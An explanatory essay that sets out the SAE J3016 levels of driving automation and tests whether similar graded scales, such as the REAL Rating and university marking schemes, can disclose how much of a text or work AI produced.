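# Driving-Style Automation Levels as a Way to Disclose What AI Wrote or Did

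## What the six driving levels define

Graded disclosure is a way of labeling work made with AI that shows how much the AI did, on a scale of several ordered steps, rather than only that someone used AI. Several proposals for it borrow from the car industry, whose engineers sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A similar scheme might show how much of a text was the AI's, or how much of an action taken on someone's behalf. Whether it can depends on what the car levels define, which is narrower than readers might expect from the numbers.

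The scheme, called SAE J3016, is published by SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. SAE first issued it in January 2014 and produced the April 2021 edition jointly with the international standards organization ISO. That edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a 41-page set of definitions and is not binding. The committee calls it "a convention based upon reasoned agreement" and warns against treating it as a safety test. A feature that doesn't meet the definition of Level 4 belongs at another level, but is not necessarily unsafe. The committee's first purpose was to clarify what role, if any, the human driver has while the automation is running.

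### The task that the levels divide

Each level splits one job between a person and a machine. SAE International calls this job the dynamic driving task, meaning all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It has six subtasks:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- monitoring the surroundings
- responding to what happens there
- planning maneuvers
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals

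The list is based on a division of driving that J. A. Michon published in 1985. Operational effort covers split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration. Tactical effort covers choices made while driving, such as whether to overtake and how fast to go. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to travel, and by what route. The dynamic driving task includes operational and tactical effort but excludes strategic effort, which is important when people apply the levels to something other than driving.

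To count as driving automation, a system must perform its share of the driving on a sustained basis, which means working both between and across outside events and responding to them. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Neither does conventional cruise control, because it holds a set speed regardless of the car in front. A car with only those two systems is at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control does qualify, because it keeps a steady gap to the vehicle ahead.

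Object and event detection and response means monitoring the surroundings and responding to them. A system that steers or controls speed always does a little of this for its own task, such as finding the lane lines or the car in front. At the lower levels, however, it cannot recognize or respond to some events, and the driver has to handle those.

Fallback is what the user or the system does when the automation fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it was built for. It often ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The committee's examples show why it distinguishes the two. In one, a car driving itself through a freeway traffic jam reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. The person in the driver's seat performs the fallback by taking over and steering around the wreck, without needing to stop.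 In another, a driverless vehicle in a city center develops a fault and performs the fallback itself. It switches on its hazard flashers, reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling over to the shoulder and parking, and summons help.

The last term, operational design domain, refers to the conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. The domain can be very narrow, and one of the committee's examples is limited to a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

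### Five questions and six levels

With these terms in hand, five questions are enough to place any feature:

1. Does the system perform either the steering or the speed control? If it does neither, the feature is at Level 0.
2. Does it perform both at the same time? If not, Level 1.
3. Does it also perform the object and event detection and response? If not, Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, Level 3.
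5. Does an operational design domain limit it? If so, Level 4. If not, Level 5.

The table gives the resulting division of work while the feature is engaged, with the level names of the 2021 edition.

| Level | Steering and speed | Object and event detection and response | Fallback | Operational design domain | Role of a person in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
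| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver, who supervises the feature |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver, who supervises the feature |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | The user, who then becomes the driver | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
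| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

The largest change for the person comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver may not need to steer or use the pedals for miles, but is still driving. They must watch both the road and the feature, and act without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 user may stop watching but must remain what SAE International calls "receptive." SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The user must notice the system's request to intervene, or obvious mechanical trouble such as a burst tire, and then take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

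At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If a passenger is asleep when the freeway ends, the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without help. Level 5 extends this to all conditions that a typically skilled human driver could handle, so a Level 5 vehicle may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. A manufacturer may limit a Level 5 feature to the United States for legal or business reasons, but not because of what the technology can do.

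### A commute at four levels

Suppose a commuter's car has adaptive cruise control, a traffic-jam feature and automated valet parking, all of which SAE International uses as examples. She drives from her house to the freeway at Level 0, with nothing engaged. On the open freeway she switches on the adaptive cruise control, which is Level 1. The system keeps the gap to the car ahead while she steers and watches the road, and she brakes if it fails to keep the gap in a curve.

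When traffic thickens, she engages the traffic-jam feature, which performs the whole dynamic driving task in dense traffic on controlled-access freeways. This is Level 3, and she is now the fallback-ready user instead of the driver. When the jam clears, the car is about to leave its operational design domain, so the system issues a request to intervene and she takes the wheel again. At the parking lot near her office, she gets out and uses a Level 4 feature to send the car to find a space with nobody on board.

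What level is the car? The question has no answer, because a level belongs to the feature engaged at a given moment. The same sensors and software may deliver all three features, and the levels change underneath them. For this reason the committee advises against the phrase "automated vehicle" and prefers wording that separates a vehicle equipped with a feature from one that the feature is operating. (Vehicles built only for driverless operation are a special case, where classifying the feature amounts to classifying the vehicle.)

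The trip has no level of its own either. The average of 0, 1, 3 and 4 is 2, but she never supervised a feature that was both steering and keeping speed that morning, which is what Level 2 describes. Giving a finished text a single number raises the same difficulty, since a person may have produced it over several days with various tools. J3016 does not solve this because it has no rule for rating a whole trip.

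### What the number stands for

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on its knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing. According to SAE International, the level can't be measured because no complete set of tests exists that could conclusively identify or verify it. The level reflects what the manufacturer intends, so it can stay the same even when experience seems to contradict it. For example, a Level 5 feature remains Level 5 when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 feature on a prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel, supervising and sometimes intervening.

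Manufacturers still cannot pick any level they like. A feature sold as Level 4 that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is a Level 3 feature, and the committee gives nearly this example. The level depends on how the design divides the duties. An hour of faultless driving proves little about that division, since a Level 2 feature could do the same on an easy road. The web glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the developer's stated level and operational design domain, taken together, as a promise to the public about what the feature can do, which seems right. Unlike a promise about future performance, a disclosure label on a finished text has to report what has already happened.

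The scheme also assigns roles to people. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running "still has the role of driver", in the committee's words, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. The system's design and the instructions to the user determine these roles, whatever the user then does. This rule is sensible in engineering and law because it keeps a duty in place when somebody neglects it. It would be an odd rule for disclosure, because a label built the same way would mean that a person was supposed to check the text, and would still be correct if no one had read it.

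### Whether the levels form a scale

SAE International describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they name categories without ranking them, as blood groups do. A higher number does not imply greater merit, more advanced technology or later deployment. For example, airport shuttles that run on a fixed, enclosed course have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep nearly everything unexpected out of their way. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

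The levels still have an order, based on how much of the dynamic driving task the system takes on, so "nominal" is too strong a word for what the committee argues. The five questions are cumulative. For example, a Level 3 feature does what a Level 2 feature does and also monitors the road. In its account of how it drew up the levels, the committee mentions a "step-wise progression" through them. Level 5 is a partial exception because it adds no new subtask and only removes the limits on conditions.

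The levels have no unit of measurement. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 adds a second direction of motion control, while the step from Level 2 to Level 3 gives the system all of the watching and changes the person's job. No one can say that these steps are the same size, or that Level 4 is twice as automated as Level 2.

The committee also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7 and gives each feature exactly one level. A feature that can reach a minimal risk condition by itself in most circumstances, but not all, is still Level 3 because a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system must always be able to perform the fallback within its operational design domain. A fractional level would obscure whether a person is needed.

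The driving levels define which duties the person still has. The levels are sharply divided because they don't depend on amounts. Someone who asks how much of a text AI wrote probably has an amount in mind, such as a percentage. A graded label for AI work could be based on duties instead, but its designers would first need a list of duties for writing, or for an agent's errands, that divides as cleanly as steering, speed control, watching the road and fallback do.

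### What the levels leave out

No level includes strategic functions, which are the decisions about whether, when and where to travel, and how to get there. SAE International regards these decisions as the user's, even when navigation software makes some of them. Even in a Level 5 car, the passenger chooses the destination. SAE International acknowledges that in a driverless ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may set the timing, plan the routes and even select destinations. It holds that the software does so according to purposes defined by a user, in this case the dispatcher or the company that sends the vehicles out.

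The driving levels do not record who decides where a vehicle goes. Two fleets would both be Level 4 even if human planners chose every trip in one and an algorithm chose every trip in the other. This omission matters little for traffic safety, since other road users care how a van is driven and hardly at all why it is going to the depot. In writing, the corresponding decisions are what to write about, for whom and why. A faithful copy of the driving levels would not record who made them.

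The level also doesn't reflect some kinds of human help. In one of the committee's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The feature is still Level 4 because the assistant only gave advice and the system did all of the driving. The rule is consistent, but a member of the public who took "Level 4" to mean "no human involved" would be wrong.

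A level number also gives almost no information about the conditions of use. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 whether it works only at low speeds, only at high speeds or at all speeds. The committee calls how the person and the system share the work orthogonal to where and when they share it, and acknowledges that it combined the two into a single set of levels for simplicity. Levels 4 and 5 have the same division of work and differ only in the operational design domain, meaning where and when the system is designed to operate. Except at Levels 0 and 5, an accurate description has to give both the level and the domain, which the committee together calls a usage specification. "Level 4" alone could describe a car that parks itself at walking pace or a taxi that drives itself across a city. An AI tool with only a level number would be just as hard to judge, since drafting contracts without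 supervision is a more serious matter than drafting routine letters without it.

### Two words the committee avoids

SAE International describes the levels in terms of who performs the dynamic driving task. It objects to the words "control" and "autonomous", which many people would use to summarize the levels. "Control" has several technical, legal and popular meanings, and "actual physical control" in law may have little to do with an engineer's control loop. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may also wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the vehicle. The committee therefore uses the word only for steering and speed, where it can define it.

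It also argues against the word "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and AI first used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. People gradually broadened it until it meant much the same as "automated", which obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside data or help. Some people reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American state laws have applied it to roughly Level 3 and above. In legal thought, autonomy means self-government, and by that definition even the most advanced driving system is not autonomous, because it runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

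The objection matters to anyone who wants to grade AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or buying things. "Autonomy" is a natural word for what such a scale would measure, but the driving levels are not a precedent for using it, because their makers considered the word and decided that it did not describe what they were classifying.

### Where the levels came from and how they have changed

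The scheme began with a report on the legal consequences of increasing vehicle automation, by T. M. Gasser and others, which Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published in 2013. The report sorted automation into levels. The SAE task force reviewed it, talked with the institute and largely adopted its levels. It then added a sixth, full driving automation, along with new level names and supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task and the minimal risk condition. The international association of car makers later aligned its own version with J3016. Despite this legal origin, SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", and a level does not by itself determine who is liable for a crash.

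The definitions in SAE J3016 have changed repeatedly. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how successive changes to the document reflected what people in the field were learning, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) covers the document's evolution and its critics. Some of the changes are substantial. Until 2021, for example, a vehicle designed only for driverless operation had to be Level 4 or 5. The 2021 edition also allows Level 3, if a remote person can notice requests and failures and take over wirelessly in practically real time.

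The current revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), was published on September 20, 2, 2026, and is 52 pages long. It keeps levels 0 to 5, and the roles it describes are still those expected at each level, not necessarily what anyone does. The most visible change is in the short descriptions. Level 2's old name, "Partial Driving Automation", gave drivers little information. The new description is "Driver support for steering AND speed", and it adds that the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed. Level 4 is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The committee made the change to make the differences among the levels easier to understand, after years in which the public had often misread them. The committee also warns, with "NOT"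 in capitals, that the new descriptions are not the definitions.

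## The case for grading AI's part in a work

The driving levels tell engineers and lawyers who is supposed to do what while a feature is running. People who want to grade AI's part in a work need something different from a number. They want it to tell a reader who wasn't there how a finished thing came to be. Their argument rarely appears all in one place, but it comes down to five premises:

1. A yes-or-no label withholds something that readers need.
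2. What readers need is to know how the person and the AI shared the work.
3. The possible ways of sharing fit into a single order, from less AI to more.
4. People understand the grades.
5. Whoever assigns the grade is honest, or somebody else can check it.

The case for a single graded label needs all five premises, but some could fail without ruling out every form of graded disclosure. For example, if the ways of sharing work with AI don't fit into one order, several short descriptions might still disclose what a single number can't. The evidence on the first premise comes next, and later sections test the other four in turn.

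### Where yes or no goes wrong

The standard example of a binary label going wrong is the "Made with AI" label used by Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the company began labeling a wider range of images, video and audio in May 2024 on the advice of its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions. The advice followed a misleading clip of President Biden that someone had edited without AI. Meta applied the label when users disclosed that they were posting AI-generated content, or when its software detected the standard indicators that AI image tools leave in a file.

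Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes widespread complaints from photographers that Meta was labeling pictures as AI-generated when they weren't. According to Meta, as summarized in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, even pictures with minor AI edits were getting the label, which surprised the people who had made them.

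Meta responded by changing the label to "AI info". It said the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations and didn't always provide enough context." The new wording no longer implied that AI had made a retouched photograph, but it also gave viewers less information. A picture with one small AI edit and a picture generated from a prompt could now carry the same label. The photographers' complaint had been about how much AI had done, which a label with only two values can't show.

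Binary descriptions can also mislead when the publisher is proud of the AI. In 2019 *The Economist* ran an interview with GPT-2, an early language model. The journalist Tom Standage typed in the questions and chose which of several answers to each to print. It was true that an AI had written every printed answer, but that description left out Standage's selection. Edwards, Perrone and Doyle (2020) object in *Transparency in Language Generation* that the magazine claimed more automation than there was, which hid Standage's part in composing the piece.

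Written disclosure policies have a similar gap. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* observes that organizations with such policies typically don't ask how or how much AI was used. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, finds that people usually disclose whether they used AI but rarely how.

A yes-or-no label for AI use also becomes less useful as AI use spreads, because once nearly every page earns a "yes", the label no longer helps readers tell pages apart. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly published web pages contain some AI-generated content. The estimate comes from a search-marketing firm and is a rough guide at best, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

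Authors have their own reason to want more than two options. Goumiri and colleagues worry that audiences lump spelling correction and noise reduction together with generated text, and dismiss any work that used AI. A scale would let authors disclose that they used a helpful tool without seeming to have had AI do the whole job. *We need to be able to talk about AI use*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues for avoiding a "binary confession or denial". It also suggests using levels to set rules, so a university could permit Level 2 and prohibit Level 4.

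### The reply that a simple label gets seen

A defender of the plain label can answer that people will at least see it, whereas almost nobody reads the details. Meta's figures for October 1 to 29, 2024 are the best evidence that so few people read them. The company counted a "view" each time the label appeared on a screen, and an "action" when someone interacted with it, such as by clicking to learn more.

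| Platform | Label views | Label actions | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | 1 in 15,000 |
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | 1 in 300 |

So very few of the people who scroll past a label see what sits behind a click. Meta counted a view whether or not the user looked at the label, so the figures don't show that anyone noticed it. They also don't show that people would ignore a grade printed on the label itself. A single digit takes up no more room than the word "AI", but readers would need a key to understand it, and the key would probably sit behind a click. Some labels are also harder to find now. Social Media Today reports that the AI disclosure on Facebook and Instagram ads is behind the three-dot menu.

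Sometimes, too, viewers need to know only that AI was used. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) describes one such case. On June 15, 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but nobody at Meta reviewed it and it got no label. Meta's software could automatically apply the "AI Info" label only to still images. For video and audio, Meta relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, and this user had not. Viewers needed to know that the scene was fake, and rating the video Level 5 would have added nothing to that.

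The same decision describes two further labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", which Meta's policy staff can add by hand when altered media is especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter. These go beyond a yes-or-no label, but they sort posts by the danger of deception rather than by how much the AI did. The Oversight Board wants Meta to use them far more often and to make provenance details (a file's recorded history) visible wherever they exist. The Board therefore agrees that "AI Info" alone is too little, but it does not conclude that Meta should grade the AI's contribution.

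European regulators dropped the distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content that appeared in an early draft of the EU's voluntary labeling code, then brought back a coarse version of it as a choice of icon. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced in March that the drafters had "completely removed" the distinction, in a revision meant to simplify the code and make it less burdensome to follow. The final code came out on June 10, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). It came with a set of official icons, and eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* lists variants for fully AI-generated content, partially modified content and AI use in general.

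The first premise holds for works that people and AI make together, which are a growing share of everything published. It is weak for fabricated news footage, where the urgent question is whether the event happened. Even where the premise holds, it doesn't show that six levels are needed. Two labels, "edited with AI" and "generated by AI", would have addressed most of the photographers' complaints.

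### The 2020 levels for language

A three-page conference paper by Edwards and colleagues, who study conversational systems, first adapted the driving levels to text. They wanted a shared vocabulary so that advertising and press reports would stop misleading people about how much of a text a machine had produced. They kept six levels and most of SAE's names for them, but in effect replaced the driving task with two jobs, producing the wording and selecting what appears.

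| Level | Who produces the wording | Who selects what appears | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Fully human-written language | Person | Person | Writing with spell check |
| 1, Language assistance | Person | Person, in a script that then runs automatically | Phone menus, tightly limited chatbots |
| 2, Partial automation | Person or system | The other one | Twitter bots built with Tracery, texts made with Voicebox |
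| 3, Conditional automation | System | Person | *The Economist*'s GPT-2 interview |
| 4, High automation | System | System, within one domain or task | The text adventure game *AI Dungeon* |
| 5, Fully automated language | System | System, in any domain | None in 2020 |

The two examples at Level 2 differ in who chooses the words. With Tracery, a person writes sentence templates with gaps and lists of words to fill them, and the program picks from the lists. Voicebox is a predictive keyboard that a user can train on, say, one singer's lyrics. It suggests words, and the user builds a text by picking them one at a time.

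Of the text scales, this one follows J3016's construction most closely. It defines levels by who does which job, and its last step only removes a limit on where the system works, as Level 5 does for cars. But the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is unclear, because Level 2 includes language that a system generates and a person selects, which is also the core of Level 3. The size of the pieces separates Voicebox (single words) from the GPT-2 interview (whole answers), yet the definitions don't state how large a piece has to be. J3016 rules out such overlap by requiring every feature to have exactly one level.

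The top of the scale is also out of date. Level 5 required a system that could handle both practical transactions and open-ended social conversation without modification, and according to the paper, none existed at the time. Ordinary chatbots now do both. The paper applies its levels to both texts and systems, but in 2026 a text's level often differs from that of the system used to write it. For example, somebody who asks a chatbot for five versions of a paragraph and prints the best one has produced a Level 3 text with a Level 5 system.

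### The REAL Rating

Goumiri and colleagues work at Real Good AI, a nonprofit organization, and published their rating in 2026. They cite J3016 as a conceptual parallel and argue that the car industry gained by replacing the loose idea of "self-driving" with levels of required human intervention. Their scale covers text, images, audio, video and software:

- **Level 0, No AI.** A person created everything without AI tools.
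- **Level 1, Automation.** AI did only basic refinement, such as spell-checking, grammar correction or audio cleanup.
- **Level 2, Brainstorming.** AI helped with ideas, outlines or summaries of outside information, but a person constructed the final output.
- **Level 3, Moderate AI.** The work contains generated components, but they aren't its main focus and don't alter its core meaning. Filling in the edge of an image is one example.
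- **Level 4, Major AI.** The AI's contribution is substantial. In a text, it equals that of a human co-author. In an image, the generated part is unique, central or large.
- **Level 5, Full AI.** The work came entirely from prompts, or someone copied a whole document from a language model, "regardless of subsequent human editing". The level also covers products whose users interact directly with an AI model.

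A creator finds the level by answering yes-or-no questions in a decision tree. Visual material, audio and text each have their own tree, and the text tree also covers software code, scripts and song lyrics. The first questions cover the AI's basic role, such as whether the creator consulted a generative model for ideas or started from synthetic source material. The answers lead to either a low-involvement branch (Level 0 or 1) or a high-involvement branch (Levels 2 to 5). Further questions about the workflow determine the exact level.

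A work that mixes media gets a level for each medium, and the highest level becomes the rating for the whole work. In the paper's example, a video game with code and 3D models made by people (both Level 0) and background music generated by AI (Level 4) is rated Level 4. The rule is easy to apply, and nobody can hide a heavily generated part behind a large amount of handmade work. But it also gives this game the same rating as one in which AI had a Level 4 share of the code, the models and the music.

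The result goes on a standard mark, which Real Good AI has released into the public domain. The mark goes on a document's title page or header, in a corner of an image, or in the footer of an email. A recorded video only needs to show it for the first three seconds, but a live broadcast keeps it on screen because viewers may join at any time.

In the paper's examples from academic research, small differences in the tools used can change the level. Researchers who run an ordinary grammar checker are at Level 1. Those who ask a language model to "lightly edit this paragraph for spelling, grammar, clarity and conciseness" are at Level 3, even though the edits must not change the meaning. There is a reason for the gap, because a language model can rewrite a sentence, while a spell checker only corrects it. But many grammar tools now run on language models, so two writers who use similar tools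 for the same purpose could be rated two levels apart. Goumiri and colleagues rate their own paper Level 2 because they used AI to brainstorm and summarize research.

### Other scales

*TAS-5* (Poynton and Rahnama, 2025) proposes a Transparent Authorship Standard with five levels. Aaron Poynton chairs the American Society for AI, and Hossein Rahnama is a professor at the MIT Media Lab. Their standard covers more than most, including software code, strategic planning and academic references as well as the usual media. It has a narrative format and an abbreviated one, to suit both public audiences and institutions that need precision. Offering both is a sensible way to handle readers' limited attention, because a short mark can go where people will see it and the longer statement can give details to those who want them.

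Universities have built scales for their own staff. The University of Rhode Island's *CYPHER AI Usage Marking* (2026) runs from A0, "Human Authored", to A5, "Fully AI-Generated". The upper levels depend heavily on how much a person checked the work. At A3, AI drafted portions of the text and the author verified and revised them. At A4, AI generated most or all of the content and a person reviewed it only at a high level. At A5, there was minimal or no human review. The university also recommends that people whose messages mostly fall at one level put that mark in their email signature, but the mark will be wrong for any message written differently. The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) are looser. They offer researchers a taxonomy of automation levels as an aid and leave disclosure to the judgment of the project's lead.

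Individuals have also made scales. *Introducing the Fritz Scale*, by a software engineer who gives his name as Fritz, has five levels, starting at One for human-only work. He advises against fractional ratings such as "1.5" or "3.2". He would rate each component of a video game separately, unlike REAL, which uses the single highest rating. He also rates the parts of his own project separately. The concept is a Two because he explored its details with an AI tool, and the icon and web page are each a One.

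The four levels of the *Human or AI Authorship Declaration Standard* are AI Free, Human Written, AI Enhanced and AI Written. Its worked example, a declaration from a book by P. Duignan, takes a whole paragraph and never names a level. It lists which programs checked the grammar, which feature Duignan left unused, how many sentences changed (under 5%) and which chatbots helped to search for information. "Human Written" seems the nearest level, but it allows AI only for punctuation, spelling and grammar suggestions, not for searching for information.

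These scales can rate the same piece of work differently, though they look interchangeable. The table shows where three ways of working would fall on each scale, based on the published descriptions.

| What happened | REAL (0–5) | Rhode Island (A0–A5) | Fritz (One–Five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model lightly edits a person's paragraph for grammar and clarity | 3 | A1 | Two |
| AI suggests ideas and an outline, and a person writes every word | 2 | A2 | Two |
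| AI writes the whole draft, and a person carefully reviews and edits it | 5 | A3 | Four |

A conversion chart could reconcile the scales' different numbers, but not their different orders. The REAL scale ranks light editing by a language model above help with ideas, while Rhode Island ranks help with ideas above editing. Each order makes sense on its own terms, because REAL gives more weight to generated words in the finished text and Rhode Island gives more to influence on the content. The third premise addresses whether any one order could be right.

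### How far the scales follow J3016

J3016 divides duties between the driver and the system, while most of the text scales estimate how much the AI contributed. The REAL Rating uses words such as "substantial" and "large part" to mark the boundaries between its levels. Two honest people are more likely to disagree about whether a contribution was substantial than about whether anyone read the draft. The Rhode Island scale never mentions cars, but its upper levels depend on who was watching the AI, so in one respect it is closer to the driving levels than REAL is. However, its levels describe what the person did, whereas a driving level defines what the person is supposed to do.

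The scales also differ from J3016, and from each other, on whether a higher number is worse. Goumiri and colleagues say a "critical function" of their levels is to demonstrate increasing risk, with the opportunity for bias, false output and loss of human agency growing from Level 1 to Level 5. SAE International required its levels to be descriptive rather than normative, and it denies that they rank features by merit. Rhode Island likewise says its marking is "not a ranking" and warns users not to read the level as a measure of effort, quality or reliability.

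REAL's claim is doubtful as a general rule, because risk depends at least as much on the subject and the checking as on the AI's share. A Level 2 paper can repeat an invented finding from an AI summary of the literature, even in sentences that a person wrote with care, while a Level 5 picture of a dragon on a birthday card can hardly mislead anyone. Still, readers do want a label to help them decide how closely to look, and a grade with no bearing on that would be of little use. Goumiri and colleagues also state that the levels are not a judgment on creators, but a mark that warns of risk will probably feel like one to the person whose work carries it.

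Edwards and colleagues use the ambiguous word "control" in their summary of the driving levels, putting humans "in control" up to Level 2 and the system in control from Level 3. SAE International avoids the word because of that ambiguity, which also arises in writing. In the GPT-2 interview, the model wrote every answer but Standage could discard any of them, so either could be described as in control. A disclosure can avoid the problem by stating who wrote the text and who chose what to keep, as the paper's own definitions mostly do. The summary also gives cruise control as its example of Level 1, but only adaptive cruise control belongs there.

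Because the REAL Rating rates finished works, it also needs a rule for combining levels, which J3016 does not have. Its rule gives the whole work the level of its highest-rated part. Under that rule, the commuter's whole trip would be Level 4 because the car parked itself at the end, even though part of the drive was manual. Fritz's advice to rate components separately is closer to J3016, but it produces several labels where the public might want one.

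The numbers also serve different purposes. SAE's levels are shorthand for people who can look up the definitions, and SAE International expects buyers to learn what a feature can and can't do from other sources, such as the owner's manual. REAL's mark is meant for "immediate and intuitive recognition" by anyone who glances at a thumbnail, and a digit is much harder to understand at a glance than with its definition at hand.

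REAL departs most from J3016 at Level 5, which includes products whose users interact directly with an AI model. An accounting program written by hand is Level 5 if its help window runs on a chatbot, and so is a novel that someone generated from one prompt and never read. A buyer who sees the mark can't tell whether AI made the product or whether the product will answer questions with AI, and these call for different precautions. Goumiri and colleagues combined the two on purpose, because they want to disclose AI's part in both "product creation and user experience". The problem doesn't arise in J3016, which classifies only how a vehicle is driven. A car with no driving automation would be Level 0 even if AI had designed every part of it.

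## Performing the task and being the author

A driving level records who is supposed to drive. The second premise of the case for graded labels applies this to texts, and is that readers need to know how the person and the AI shared the work. But whoever does the writing may not be the author, because people use "author" for several different relations to a work.

### What "author" can mean

A hospital leaflet on how to prepare for an operation might involve a surgeon who supplies the ideas, a copywriter who writes the words, a department head who decides what the leaflet says, and the hospital, which is responsible if the advice harms somebody. Each has some claim to be the author. Usually one person does all four jobs, so nobody needs to tell them apart, but an AI system can take over some of them and not others. The sociologist Erving Goffman's 1979 essay "Footing" similarly distinguishes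 who voices the words in speech, who composes them and whose position they express.

American courts have had to choose among these meanings, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) reviews their main decisions. In an 1884 case, a lithography company argued that a photograph had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed, defining an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and noted that the photographer had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and drawn out the expression he wanted.

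In 1989 the Court considered a sculpture that a nonprofit organization had conceived and an artist had made. It held that the artist was an author, because an author is the person who turns an idea into "a fixed, tangible expression". An appeals court in the same dispute ruled that commissioning a work and giving detailed suggestions doesn't make someone an author, since suggestions are only ideas.

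Doing the physical work doesn't by itself make someone the author either. In *Andrien*, a customer asked a printer to rescale a collection of maps, reletter the street names and mark the diving sites. The printer did the work, but the customer had specified it so closely that only "simple transcription" remained, and the court named the customer as the author. So under US copyright law, neither bare ideas nor labor as such count toward authorship. It depends on who settled the form of the expression, which is close to producing the words but not quite the same.

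Medical journals apply a broader test. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) lists the four conditions set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. An author must contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically revise it, approve the final version, and be accountable for its accuracy or integrity. These conditions correspond roughly to the four jobs behind the leaflet, and an author must take part in all four.

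The philosopher Donal Khosrowi and colleagues proposed a framework for dividing credit when people and AI create something together. As Fang and colleagues summarize it, credit depends on each contributor's control, originality, time and effort, leadership, and directness. A chatbot could rank high on directness, because its sentences appear in the final text, and low on leadership, because somebody else chose the argument.

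### Matching the parts of driving to the parts of writing

Asking "who performed the task?" about a text would make sense only if writing were a task with parts like those of driving. The table pairs each element of J3016 with its nearest counterpart in writing.

| Element of J3016 | Nearest counterpart in writing | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control | Wording | Partly. Both are the continuous, hands-on work, but a change of wording can change the claim |
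| Maneuver planning | Putting the points in order | Partly. An outline can settle the argument as well as the order |
| Object and event detection and response | Noticing errors and gaps | Partly. An error in a draft stays put until somebody looks for it |
| Fallback | Repairing or replacing a failed draft | Poorly. Usually nothing signals that the draft has failed |
| Minimal risk condition | Leaving the draft unpublished | Yes, but every draft starts out that way |
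| Operational design domain | The kinds of text a tool handles well | Yes for tools, no for finished texts |
| Strategic functions, which no level covers | Purpose, audience and thesis | No. They lie outside the driving task but at the center of authorship |

A small change to a sentence can change what a work says, whereas a small steering correction leaves the destination unchanged, so wording matches steering less closely than it first appears to. Replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" in a medical abstract, for example, turns a possibility into a finding. Wording therefore includes some of the decisions that J3016 would call strategic, and whoever polishes the sentences can make those decisions without meaning to.

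Noticing errors is more similar in driving and writing than it first appears. SAE International counts a system's own undiagnosed errors among the events that somebody must detect, and checking an AI draft is mostly a search for such errors. A Level 2 driver has to catch a mistake within seconds, whereas an editor can check the draft against a reference book a week later. That makes supervision easier for writers, but also much easier to skip, since a wrong date in a biography doesn't cause a crash.

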